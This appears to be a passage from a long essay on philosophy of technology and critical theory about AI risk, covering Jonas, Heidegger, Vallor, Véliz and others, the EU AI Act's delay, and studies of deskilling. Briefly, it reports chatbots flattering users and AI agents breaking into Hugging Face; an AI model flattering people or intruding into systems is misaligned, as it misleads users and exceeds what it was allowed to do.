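Court practice therefore rebuts the claim that rights never come in degrees, but it only partly supports the Act. A judge hears from the person whose rights are at stake and makes the government justify what it did. Under the Act, legislators choose the categories in advance, and the provider, who wants to sell the system, makes most of the detailed judgments. Proportionality is a better model for the fundamental rights impact assessment, if the welfare office considers whether it could manage without the system and claimants can challenge its answer in court.

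Few people can test any of this, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The duties for listed uses were originally due to apply in August 2026. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, with effect from 2 December 2026. The delay gives companies and standards bodies time to prepare. Job applicants are still protected against discrimination and misuse of their data, but until December 2027 employers can screen them with software that nobody has had to assess under the Act.

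## Philosophy of technology and what AI does to people

Some philosophers of technology think that nobody can prepare for a great catastrophe by estimating its probability. Others study how technologies change the people who use them, even when nothing goes wrong and nobody's rights are violated.

### Jonas's imperative of responsibility

In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), the philosopher Hans Jonas argues that older ethics is inadequate for modern technology. Rules such as "love thy neighbour" dealt with people who were alive at the same time and usually close by, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for effects that appeared much later. The effects of modern technology spread across the world, add up and often cannot be reversed, so each generation faces situations that experience has not prepared it for.

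Jonas concludes that the more power people have, the more they have a duty to know about the effects of their actions. They can never quite fulfil this duty, because their ability to build things grows faster than their ability to predict what those things will do. Jonas thinks this ignorance is a reason for restraint, whereas a forecaster might respond to it by giving a wider range of probabilities.

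Jonas words his new imperative in several ways, the simplest being "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". Immanuel Kant's older test is whether everyone could follow a rule without contradiction. Jonas points out that wanting people to be happy now and humanity to end afterwards involves no contradiction, so Kant's test cannot rule it out. The new imperative is meant more for governments than for individuals. Jonas worries that elected governments will neglect it because people who do not yet exist have no lobby.

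Jonas admits he cannot fully justify the imperative. He thinks only metaphysics could show that humanity ought to continue, and that modern science has undermined the idea that nature contains any such "ought".

### Putting the bad prognosis first

Jonas returned to the problem in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. When experts disagree about what a powerful technology will do, he wants decision makers to give the bad prognosis more weight than the good one. Evolution proceeds in small steps and can survive its mistakes, but engineers take large steps and may not be able to correct theirs. People also come to depend on a technology and then find it hard to give up.

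Jonas recommends a "heuristics of fear", which means imagining what might be lost in order to discover what we value. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) explains in *The Heuristics of Fear* that we recognise what is important when we see that it is at stake. Parents who picture a school where AI does all the teaching might realise that they value teachers for more than exam results.

Critics say that the priority for bad prognoses is either unlimited precaution or an expected-value argument in disguise. Suppose a government thinks that the chance of human extinction is 3% if it lets a company proceed with a new AI system and 1% if it makes the company pause. There are at least three ways to turn Jonas's rule into a calculation:

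- If extinction has an infinitely negative value, both options are infinitely bad, and the government cannot choose between them.
- If extinction has a very large but finite negative value, Jonas is an ordinary maximiser who cares a great deal about extinction.
- If the government must minimise the chance of extinction before it considers anything else, it should pause whatever the cost. This is close to Bostrom's Maxipok, and it would also favour a permanent authoritarian government that slightly reduced the risk.

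The last of these is a serious worry, because Jonas did suggest that an ecological crisis might make tyranny necessary. But his rule is mainly about what people may gamble with. He argues that people may risk the existence of humanity, which belongs to everyone, only to escape a comparable disaster, not to make life better. This is a side-constraint, and it resembles the objection that a company may not endanger people without their consent.

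The constraint rules out Bostrom's proposal to accept a high risk of extinction in return for lives of about 1,400 years. Jonas also doubts that such lives would be an improvement. If hardly anyone died, there would be room for very few births, so few people would be seeing the world for the first time. He also suggests that we may need a fixed limit to our lives to motivate us to make our days count. A 30-year-old with cancer could reasonably object that, even if we need a limit, 30 years is too short.

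Like other side-constraints, Jonas's rule needs a threshold of probability. But a government applying the rule only has to decide whether a threat is credible, without weighing the threat against the benefits.

A government that follows the rule will also look foolish if it succeeds, because the disaster will not have happened. Jonas thought mocking the alarmists afterwards would be very unjust, because the "prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). That is a fair defence of warnings that people acted on, but someone who gave a baseless warning could use it too.

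### Anders on what people cannot imagine

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb, thought that people had become able to make things whose effects they could not imagine, unlike utopians, who imagine a world they cannot make. He called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire for humanity. A pilot can picture killing one person and be horrified, but can't picture killing 100,000 people, and so may find the larger killing easier.

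Experiments support part of this. In an American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

Defenders of expected value draw the opposite lesson from such results. They argue that if we feel hardly any difference between 2,000 and 200,000, we should multiply instead of relying on our feelings. Anders would reply that a person can type eight billion deaths into a spreadsheet and still not care enough to act. He wanted people to exercise their moral imagination until their feelings caught up with their power. The two responses are compatible, since people can use multiplication to identify the greater danger and imagination to motivate themselves to prevent it.

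Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, complains that researchers who study human extinction have largely ignored older work by Anders and others. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the subject had produced three serious books and one major paper in recent years, but these earlier writers had been discussing closely related questions since the Second World War.

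### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy builds on Jonas and Anders. He thinks people often fail to prevent disasters because they do not believe what they know. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that war with Germany had seemed both probable and impossible before 1914. Once the war began, it seemed natural to think it had been coming all along. Dupuy doubts that better probability estimates would help, since people can accept that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and carry on as before.

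In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002, roughly "For an enlightened doomsaying"), Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposes that people treat the catastrophe as fated. He asks us to think of the future as fixed and to choose our actions in response to it, whereas we usually think of it as a tree whose branches depend on our choices. The future we expect must then be one that our reaction to it would bring about.

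This leads to a paradox in which believing a prediction makes it false. If people believe that a catastrophe is certain and prevent it, their belief was false. If they expect no catastrophe, they do nothing and it happens. The biblical prophet Jonah had this problem. He told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall, so they repented and God spared it.

Dupuy's answer is that people should regard the catastrophe as certain to happen, barring an accident. The image of the future must be terrible enough to repel them and credible enough to make them act, and the possible accident keeps it from being simply false. His model is nuclear deterrence. He thinks leaders avoid nuclear war because the weapons hang over them like a fate, and near misses remind them of this without destroying anyone.

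Dupuy insists that the gap in the fate is not a probability, but an ordinary probability would solve the logical part of the problem. Suppose a catastrophe has a 60% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in a public forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by half a point. If the forecast is c%, the true chance is 60 − 0.5c. A forecaster who announces 40% will be right, because 60 − 20 = 40. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast of this kind generally exists if people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast.

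Dupuy could still be right that a 40% chance of disaster would not frighten anyone enough. That is a claim about psychology, and the fear of a fated disaster may fade if the disaster keeps not happening. Treating catastrophes as fated also gives a government no way to choose between them. If an AI disaster and a pandemic are both certain barring an accident, officials still need probability estimates to decide how to divide their budget.

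### Heidegger on enframing

Jonas and Anders had both studied with Martin Heidegger, who thought the greatest danger of technology was how it changes the way things appear to us, rather than a catastrophe. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he accepts that technology is a means to human ends, but thinks this description leaves out that change.

Heidegger compares an old wooden bridge over the Rhine, which joined the banks and left the river as it was, with a hydroelectric plant, which turns the river into a supplier of water power. Even someone who goes to admire the river may see an attraction supplied by the holiday industry. In the same way, a mining company sees the ground as a deposit of coal, and an airline sees a plane on the runway as transport ready for use. Heidegger calls things that appear like this "standing-reserve", meaning stock available to be ordered. He calls the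 outlook that makes everything appear this way "enframing".

People can appear this way too. Heidegger mentions the phrase "human resources" and talk of the supply of patients for a clinic. He thinks the danger is that enframing will drive out every other way of seeing things, until we no longer notice that there were others. He does not think this is inevitable, and he denies that the machines themselves are the danger.

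Hecker applies this idea to research on existential risk, which turns the future into what the thesis calls a "technological optimisation problem". The description fits Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence, in which human lives are a number of years to maximise. But counting people does not always mean treating them as stock. A doctor might count the patients a treatment would save because each of them matters.

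Heidegger's account also does little to help someone make a particular decision. The hospital's diagnostic program makes patients appear as images to sort, but so does an X-ray machine, and Heidegger doesn't explain which of them to refuse. Andrew Feenberg, a critical theorist, similarly complains that Heidegger treats all modern technology alike.

### Thomson on settling for less

In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), the American philosopher Iain Thomson tries to draw some practical advice from Heidegger. He describes enframing as a drive to get the most for the least, which people eventually apply to themselves. He thinks Heidegger first recognised this in Nazi eugenics, in which the state treated people as material to improve or discard. Heidegger had himself joined the Nazi party and hoped in vain to steer it.

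Thomson's best example is cheating with AI. If students think education is a way to get the highest-paid job for the least work, it is rational for them to have a chatbot write their essays. Better detection alone doesn't change this attitude. Thomson would teach students that education is for developing their own abilities, so that they have a reason to do the work. He is probably too confident that this would prevent cheating, since deadlines could still push students who agree with him to cheat.

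Thomson also fears that people will lower their standards. A reader may soon be able to order a story in the style of a favourite author, with the reader as the hero. He guesses that it might be 70% as good as the author's own work, and that many readers will decide this is good enough. They will then get stories that match their existing tastes instead of discovering anything new.

The 70% is a guess based largely on GPT-4. AI's results in the mathematical olympiad and in forecasting tournaments have since undermined Thomson's view that it will stay well below the best human work. When AI does better work than any person, someone who uses it isn't settling for less. Thomson's other argument doesn't depend on how good AI is. He holds that people improve by trying hard at something they care about, feeling terrible when it goes badly and elated when it goes well. A person who orders the finished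 product misses all of this.

Thomson recommends what Heidegger called a "free relation" to technology, not a rejection of AI. In such a relation, people use technology to notice things they would otherwise have missed, as astronomers do with telescopes. A student who asks a chatbot for objections to an essay may have this relation to it, but one who asks it to write the essay does not. This distinction gives users some guidance, but it is harder for a school to apply because both students use the same program.

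Thomson is less persuasive about catastrophe. He attributes fears of superintelligence partly to a morbid hunger for the end of the world, but people can fear a real danger for bad reasons. In a footnote, he dismisses the philosopher David Chalmers's estimate of a 25% chance of conscious computers within a decade as seemingly arbitrary and inflated. But calling it inflated implies that the chance is lower, which is a rough estimate of his own. He concedes that Heidegger says too little about practical solutions, and that a patient may die of the symptoms while doctors look for the deeper cause.

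### Verbeek on how devices shape choices

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek studies particular devices instead of technology as a whole. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), he argues that devices mediate between people and the world by helping to shape what people perceive and feel responsible for.

His main example is ultrasound in pregnancy. A scan shows the fetus as a separate individual and a possible patient. Doctors can also measure the fluid at the back of its neck to estimate the chance that it has Down's syndrome. The parents then have to decide whether to have a further test, which may carry a small risk of miscarriage, and perhaps whether to end the pregnancy. Even parents who refuse the scan have made a choice that earlier generations never faced.

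Here the probability informs the parents' decision and is also the reason they have one to make. An AI system's predictions can have a similar effect. When a welfare officer opens a file and sees a high fraud score first, the claimant appears as a suspect, and the officer may read an ordinary mistake on the form as a lie.

Verbeek thinks designers should try to anticipate such effects and take responsibility for them. For example, a designer could hide the fraud score until the officer has read the file. But we can know that a device changes how people see their choices without knowing whether the change is good. Some parents are grateful for the scan, while others regret having it.

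### Vallor on moral skills

Shannon Vallor judges such changes by their effect on character. As a virtue ethicist, she thinks ethics is mainly about becoming a good person and living well. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just things, much as they learn to build by building. In a 2015 paper, Vallor warns of "moral deskilling". Just as factory workers lost their craft skills when machines took over the work, people may lose moral skills such as patience, tact and judging what a situation requires if machines deprive them of practice.

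Robots that look after elderly parents could spare their children much exhausting work. But the children might have learned from that work how to respond to another person's needs. Vallor doesn't conclude that children should do all the work themselves, because exhausted carers learn little and may become resentful. She thinks technology can also improve moral skills if people design and use it for that purpose.

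Vallor's case for virtue is partly a response to uncertainty. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she argues that technology now changes society too unpredictably for us to rely on fixed rules or calculations of what will make people happiest. She proposes that we prepare by cultivating honesty, courage, humility, care and other virtues that are useful in many possible futures. This resembles the search for robust policies under deep uncertainty, but it focuses on developing people's characters.

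### A difficult conversation

Suppose a manager has to tell an employee that their job is ending, and asks a chatbot to write the message and handle the replies. The company estimates that managers seriously mishandle 5% of such conversations and the chatbot 2%, and it rates the harm of each mishandled conversation at 10. Over 1,000 conversations, using the chatbot reduces the expected harm from 500 to 200 and saves managers many hours, so the company tells all of them to use it.

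This estimate may be accurate, but it leaves out several things:

- *Perception.* The manager sees a text whose tone needs adjusting, and never sees the employee's face. Verbeek would expect this to change what the manager feels responsible for.
- *Skill.* The manager gets no practice in staying calm while someone is angry, or in admitting that a decision was unfair. Vallor would expect the manager to become worse at both, including at home.
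- *Respect.* The employee may feel that after ten years they deserved to hear the news from a person, even if the chatbot was kinder. For Heidegger, the company is managing a resource.

The company could add the loss of skill to its estimate if it knew how large the loss was. Respect is harder to add, because it is not a further consequence of the conversation. In 1972 Jonas was worried about electrodes and drugs that control behaviour, but his objection also fits this case. He wrote that whenever we replace "the human way of dealing with human problems" with an impersonal mechanism, we take away some of a person's dignity. He thought this was true even if everyone consented and there were no side effects. On his view, people lose some dignity in all 1,000 conversations, including the 980 that go well.

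Jonas's objection seems too strong as a general rule. A nervous manager might rehearse with a chatbot and then speak to the employee in person, and someone with an abusive relative may be better off letting a program answer the messages. It is most convincing when a person owes someone their own attention, as with an apology.

### Evidence of lost skills

Most of the evidence on lost skills concerns technical skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0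 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors were experienced, so the result is worrying, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies afterwards, including those done with AI, compared with 795 before, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths anyway.

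Randomised experiments give better evidence about people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, who practised mathematics in one of three ways:

| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Later exam score, without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
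| Version that gave teachers' hints instead of answers | 127% higher | no significant difference |

The students who used the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answers. The version that gave hints avoided the damage, which supports Vallor's view that design matters. But students who used it did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

Adults can have the same problem. In a 2026 experiment from Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code.

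These two experiments show that people may fail to acquire a skill, which is different from losing one they already have. Neither concerns moral skills. The closest evidence comes from Myra Cheng and colleagues' 2025 study of flattery by chatbots, which found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, participants who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. The researchers measured attitudes soon after the exchange, so the results do not show a lasting change in character.

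Researchers could test Vallor's claim directly by randomly assigning new managers either to delegate difficult conversations to a chatbot for a year or to hold them in person. Every manager would then hold a difficult conversation without help, and judges would rate their performance without knowing which group they had been in. If the chatbot group did worse, the company could include the loss of skill in its estimate, but it would still have to decide how much that loss matters. It might see talking to an angry employee as a skill like long division, which few people regret having forgotten.

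## Critical theory and the politics of prediction

The company that hands difficult conversations to a chatbot also decides whether its managers' lost skills count as a harm. Critical theorists study that kind of power by asking who gets to define a risk, who profits from the definition, and whom it leaves out.

### Who defines a risk

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck thought that modern societies increasingly face dangers that their own science and industry have produced, such as nuclear waste and climate change. Karl Marx had explained power under capitalism by who owns the factories. In *World at Risk* (Beck 2008), Beck suggests that power over dangers similarly depends on "relations of definition", the rules and institutions that settle what counts as a risk. He asks:

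- who decides how dangerous a product is, and who is responsible for it
- whose knowledge of causes counts, and who can demand information
- what counts as proof when people dispute the knowledge
- who decides on compensation and precautions

The manufacturer of the hospital's diagnostic program might run the safety tests itself, keep the results secret, and leave a dead patient's family to prove that a fault in the program caused the death. Its estimate of the probability of a fault might still be accurate, but the family would have had no say in what counts as a fault.

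Beck holds that every risk involves a decision. Some people make the decision and profit from it, while others suffer the side effects without having had a say. Those who decide can often shift the danger to poorer countries or later generations.

The dangers can still be real. Beck thinks that some are too large to calculate or compensate for, and that people then have to imagine the worst because they cannot rely on experience. Someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction could use this argument.

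Engineers have made a similar distinction between real dangers and the political choices involved in describing them. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) point out in *Beyond the Triplet* that a chemical store can do real harm, but analysts may treat it as an explosion hazard, a threat to groundwater or a source of slow poisoning. Proof that the store will almost never explode does not show that the water nearby is safe to drink. Troxell and colleagues also take up the political theorist Langdon Winner's complaint that calling a danger a "risk" invites long studies while the danger remains. This helps the industry whenever it is allowed to carry on until the studies are finished.

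### Interests built into a design

The critical theorist Andrew Feenberg criticized Heidegger for treating all modern technology alike, and he instead looks for power in the details of particular machines. He argues that the groups who help design a technology build their interests into it, and that people later mistake the result for a purely technical matter.

Feenberg gives the example of steamboat boilers, which exploded on American rivers for decades and killed many passengers while owners resisted the cost of safer ones. Congress imposed effective standards in 1852, and accidents fell sharply. Engineers now regard thick walls and safety valves as part of what a boiler is, although it took a political fight to require them. Feenberg calls such settled choices a "technical code". He wants more of the people affected by a technology to help decide its technical code.

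Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a modern example in 2019. American hospitals were using a program to choose which patients should get extra care. Its designers used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked the Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

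The program predicted costs quite well, but its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, and hospitals that cared about their budgets had little reason to notice. This supports Feenberg's argument but also counts against rejecting statistics altogether, because Obermeyer and colleagues needed statistics to find the problem.

### Acting on possibilities

The political geographer Louise Amoore studies software that singles people out because of what they might do. In *The Politics of Possibility* (2013), she describes how border agencies changed their methods after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agencies wanted to stop attacks that had never happened, so they could not count past cases as an insurer does. Instead, they looked for suspicious combinations in travel data, such as how someone paid for a ticket and where they had flown before. These combinations could make an ordinary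 traveller a suspect.

Suppose 10 of 100 million passengers are planning an attack, and the software flags 100,000 people, including all 10. Each person flagged has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attacker, and 99,990 innocent people face questions or a search. An official can defend the screening by saying that an attack would be terrible and a search is a small nuisance.

That defence is an expected-value argument, so the contrast between possibility and probability is less sharp than Amoore's title suggests. The difference is that the agency never has to state the 1 in 10,000. If it did, travellers could ask whether so small a chance justifies a search, and whether the same people keep being searched.

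In *Cloud Ethics* (2020), Amoore argues that an algorithm turns many possible readings of the data into a single output. An officer who sees a red flag cannot see that a slightly different threshold would have produced a green one. Amoore doubts that publishing the code would solve this, because the system's behaviour also depends on its data and on how people adjust it in use. She wants us to recover the doubt that the output hides. An agency could recover some of it by showing officers how close each case was to the threshold, though a busy officer might ignore this.

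### Véliz on predictions as commands

In *Prophecy* (April 2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions about people are often instruments of power. Martin Cohen's critical review in The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), quotes the lesson Véliz most wants readers to remember: "Predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge."

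Véliz explains the argument in *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), a podcast interview. She draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use some sentences to do something rather than to describe something, as when a registrar marries a couple by pronouncing them married. Véliz thinks a prediction sounds like a description but often works as a veiled command. "It will rain tomorrow" means roughly "take an umbrella", and when a technology executive predicts that everyone will soon use AI at work, the message is that we should get ready to buy it.

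A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but people react to what others predict about them. If a rating agency predicts that a country will have trouble paying its debts, investors may leave and cause the trouble. Véliz therefore has little objection to predictions about things. She admires the use of AI to pick out promising molecules for new antibiotics, because scientists then test the molecules in a laboratory.

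Suppose that a bank charges borrowers more interest when it thinks they are likelier to default, and that higher interest makes repayment harder. If the bank predicts a default rate of c% for some group, let the true rate be

4 + 0.6c

Suppose 4% of a bank's borrowers would default if the bank treated them as safe, and each percentage point of default that the bank predicts raises the actual rate by 0.6 points. If the bank predicts 5%, 7% will default. If it then predicts 7%, 8.2% will default, and if it keeps correcting its prediction, it will settle at 10%, because 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. An auditor who checks only accuracy will then find nothing wrong, because the prediction matches the default rate, even though the prediction causes more than half of the defaults.

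Self-fulfilling effects vary in strength. Véliz says that telling students they will fail is very likely to affect them. In 2005, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research on teachers' expectations and found that self-fulfilling effects in classrooms are real but usually small, though perhaps larger for pupils from stigmatised groups. Teachers' predictions often come true because teachers judge their pupils accurately.

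A prediction can also appear to come true because of where people look. In a 2016 simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, to a predictive policing program. The program would have sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods where police had already made many arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs about equally. Officers sent to those neighbourhoods would find more drugs and add to the records, so the prediction could seem correct without causing any crime.

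### Whether anyone can argue with a prediction

Véliz's other main objection is that people cannot contest predictions about themselves. If a bank refuses a loan because it thinks the applicant earns too little, the applicant can dispute this with a payslip. If the bank refuses because it predicts a default, the applicant has no such reply, since the default has not happened and, without a loan, never will. Véliz says that such predictions are not facts and that nobody can verify or falsify them.

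Véliz is right that a bank cannot test its prediction about an individual applicant it refuses. It could test its predictions about the whole group, though, by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and counting how many repay. In the same interview, Véliz describes a good prediction as a hypothesis that people later confirm or reject, so she cannot mean that all predictions are untestable. Her point is better put as a complaint about who is harmed when predictions go untested.

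Clear criteria also contain predictions. A rule that borrowers must earn three times their repayments gives applicants something to dispute, but the bank adopted it because it expected poorer borrowers to default. The bank makes this prediction when it sets the policy, rather than when it assesses each applicant. This helps applicants, who know what to change and can see that everyone faces the same test, though the rule may misjudge more of them than a complicated score would.

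Britain's exam results in 2020 show how much the choice of predictor can matter. With exams cancelled because of the pandemic, officials in England used an algorithm that took account of each school's past results, and it lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. After students marched against the algorithm, the government replaced its grades with the teachers' grades, which were also predictions of how students would have done. Véliz treats this as a successful revolt against prediction, but the students had objected to a prediction by people who had never met them and who marked them down for their school's past results.

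Véliz also worries about probability in law. She says that British legal insurance covers a case only if the insurer thinks it has at least a 51% chance of success. To keep a claim from being covered, wrongdoers therefore only need to make it slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. The 51% rule is also poor expected-value reasoning. Suppose a claim is worth £100,000, costs £20,000 to bring whatever the result, and has a 45% chance of success. Its expected value is £45,000 − £20,000 = £25,000, yet the insurer refuses to pay for it. The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one Véliz draws, because an insurer that made fuller use of the probabilities, by calculating expected value, would fund some claims that will probably fail.

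Cohen's main objection in The Philosopher is that Véliz's remedy amounts to opting out of society, whereas people who try to stop a war or protect a forest have to think about the future and want worldly power. The objection is partly unfair, because although Véliz recommends novels, humour and talking to strangers, in the interview she also asks lawyers to press their clients and politicians for a more principled system, and encourages people both to predict and to prepare.

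### Mühlhoff and Birhane on whom ethics is for

The German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff criticises AI ethicists as well as AI companies. *The Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff 2025) argues that today's systems depend on data that millions of users supply without meaning to. One of its central ideas is predictive privacy. If a small share of a platform's users reveal that they have depression, the platform can learn which habits go with it and guess who else is depressed. Those other users can't protect themselves by withholding their diagnosis. Individual consent is therefore a weak defence, because users who agree to share their data also expose those who don't.

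In the book's closing chapter, *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff lists the questions ethicists should start with, including who benefits, who gains power, who gets a hearing and what business model is behind the product. He thinks that researchers who measure fairness or remove bias often repair the industry's products for free and distract people from asking whether they want those products at all. In his view, ethicists should criticise the existing arrangements before proposing rules. He sees the "alignment problem" as how to align companies with the public, and his solution is to regulate the companies.

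Mühlhoff openly writes for sympathetic readers and doesn't try to win over sceptics. He also prefers his account of AI, as a network of machines, users and companies, because it makes room for criticism, not because it is truer. This is awkward for a critic of corporate stories, since a company could equally choose the account of AI that best serves its own purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to persuade a sceptic before governments restrict anyone, and Mühlhoff's proposals for regulation would also have to meet that standard.

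The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane starts with the people a system harms most. In *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), she rejects the idea of a detached observer who sorts people by their fixed properties. Drawing on Black feminist thought and other traditions, she argues that people become who they are through relationships, so we can learn little from a record of someone's past behaviour without knowing the circumstances that shaped it. She wants designers to put understanding before prediction. For example, a school that can predict which pupils will drop out might ask why they leave before it ranks them by risk.

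People affected by a predictive system often know things that its designers don't. A claimant may know that the welfare office's website crashes every Monday, which explains the missed deadlines that a fraud-detection program treats as suspicious. But Birhane's approach needs a way to identify the people worst affected, who may not be the most vocal. Black patients whom the American hospital program passed over had no way of knowing it, and researchers had to compare thousands of records to identify them.

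### Scores and forecasts of catastrophe

Véliz, Mühlhoff and Birhane mostly discuss predictions about individuals. Critics sometimes extend these arguments to p(doom), but a credit score and an extinction forecast differ in two important ways.

A credit score applies to one applicant, who may lose a loan because of how similar people behaved, whereas a forecast that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone doesn't single anyone out and so can't treat one person worse than another. If the forecast leads to restrictions, they will most likely fall on companies that build AI, which can afford lawyers to contest them.

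Predictions also tend to have opposite effects on their own accuracy in the two cases. A bank's prediction of default can cause the default, whereas a warning of catastrophe may lead people to prevent it, as in Dupuy's problem of the prophet whom people believe.

Some forecasts about AI fit Véliz's account. If every company expects a rival to build superintelligence soon, each has a reason to hurry, and the expectation helps to bring superintelligence about. Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year or two, is a milder example. Chipmakers used it to plan their research, which helped to keep it true. It was a prediction about what engineers would do as well as about chips. Véliz's argument therefore applies better to the claim that superintelligence is inevitable than to the claim that it would be dangerous.

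Amoore's work also suggests that border agencies, like people who fear extinction, act on unlikely possibilities because the stakes are high. The agencies place the burden of their caution on strangers, often without telling them. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify the restrictions they base on forecasts therefore applies to these agencies too.

### Studies of how people talk about AI risk

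Several researchers have examined the arguments about extinction as public speech. Westerstrand and colleagues use the critical theorist Jürgen Habermas's account of honest communication, in which a speaker implicitly claims that a statement is true, that it is sincere, and that it fits norms the listeners can accept. They test selected speeches, open letters and policies against these three claims, and conclude that the warning about superintelligence at least partly fails on all three.

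They argue against its truth on philosophical grounds, claiming that intelligence belongs to living people who share a world and that no arrangement of matter will produce it. Even if that is right about understanding, a system that plans and hacks well enough could be dangerous without having a mind. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face whether or not they understood what they were doing.

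Their evidence about sincerity is more concrete. Sam Altman warned of extinction while leading OpenAI, which was trying to build the technology and lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. Elon Musk signed a letter calling for a pause while investing in his own AI company. Westerstrand and colleagues admit that they can't know what anyone thinks and that some speakers are probably sincere. On norms, they object that the warnings rest on Western ideas and neglect people whom AI already harms, such as low-paid Kenyan workers who labelled data for ChatGPT. This complaint about priorities is serious, though extinction would kill those workers too.

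*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. The texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to kill everyone; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies how AI harms marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev examine each text's picture of the future, social values, and views of technology and human agency. They find that all three camps treat the future as largely fixed unless people do what the camp recommends. DAIR, for example, expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist.

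This comparison is unusually fair because it includes the critics. But one text is a small sample of a camp, and someone who believes in human agency can also make the conditional claim that "disaster will happen unless we stop". Oldenburg and Papyshev also say they have not traced how these ideas reach policymakers.

In the broadest of these studies, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and irrelevant work, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. Many papers calculated probabilities or dates for superintelligence, but almost none discussed the chips, money, energy or politics it would depend on. Bareis and colleagues argue that the numbers make the papers seem precise and turn their authors into "experts". They offer readers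 a checklist of questions, such as whether a paper treats progress as inevitable and whether its authors stand to gain from drawing attention to AI.

Leaving out chips and power stations is a weakness in papers that predict dates, since a shortage could delay AI by years. The omission matters less in a paper about whether a superintelligence would be safe once built. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their search excluded the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place. They also had no comparison group, so we don't know whether papers on other subjects, such as nuclear fusion, discuss politics any more often.

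*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, studies the people in AI safety through their web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It argues that these activities have joined effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk into one community, whose members share moral convictions and reinforce one another's claims to knowledge. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and government.

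This helps explain why so many forecasters agree, and it is a reason to treat their estimates as less independent than they seem, as with language models trained on the same texts. It doesn't show that the shared belief is wrong. Climate scientists also attend the same conferences, give one another prizes and advise governments, but they can point to measurements that outsiders can check. AI forecasters mostly lack such measurements.

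### Whether warnings of extinction serve the industry

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the AI industry cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and thereby imposed the story that its products might destroy humanity. He wrote the piece after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

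Companies can gain from warnings that AI might overpower humanity, because the warnings make their products sound powerful and therefore worth investing in. Politicians who believe the warnings are likely to ask the companies for advice, and strict rules can be harder for small rivals to afford. Before Britain's AI summit in November 2023, 122 organisations complained in an open letter that the discussion was dominated by industry and neglected the people they represented. According to Westerstrand and colleagues, the government had by then closed its independent advisory board on AI ethics and set up a task force, led by a technology investor, that recruited from AI companies and from groups concerned with superintelligence.

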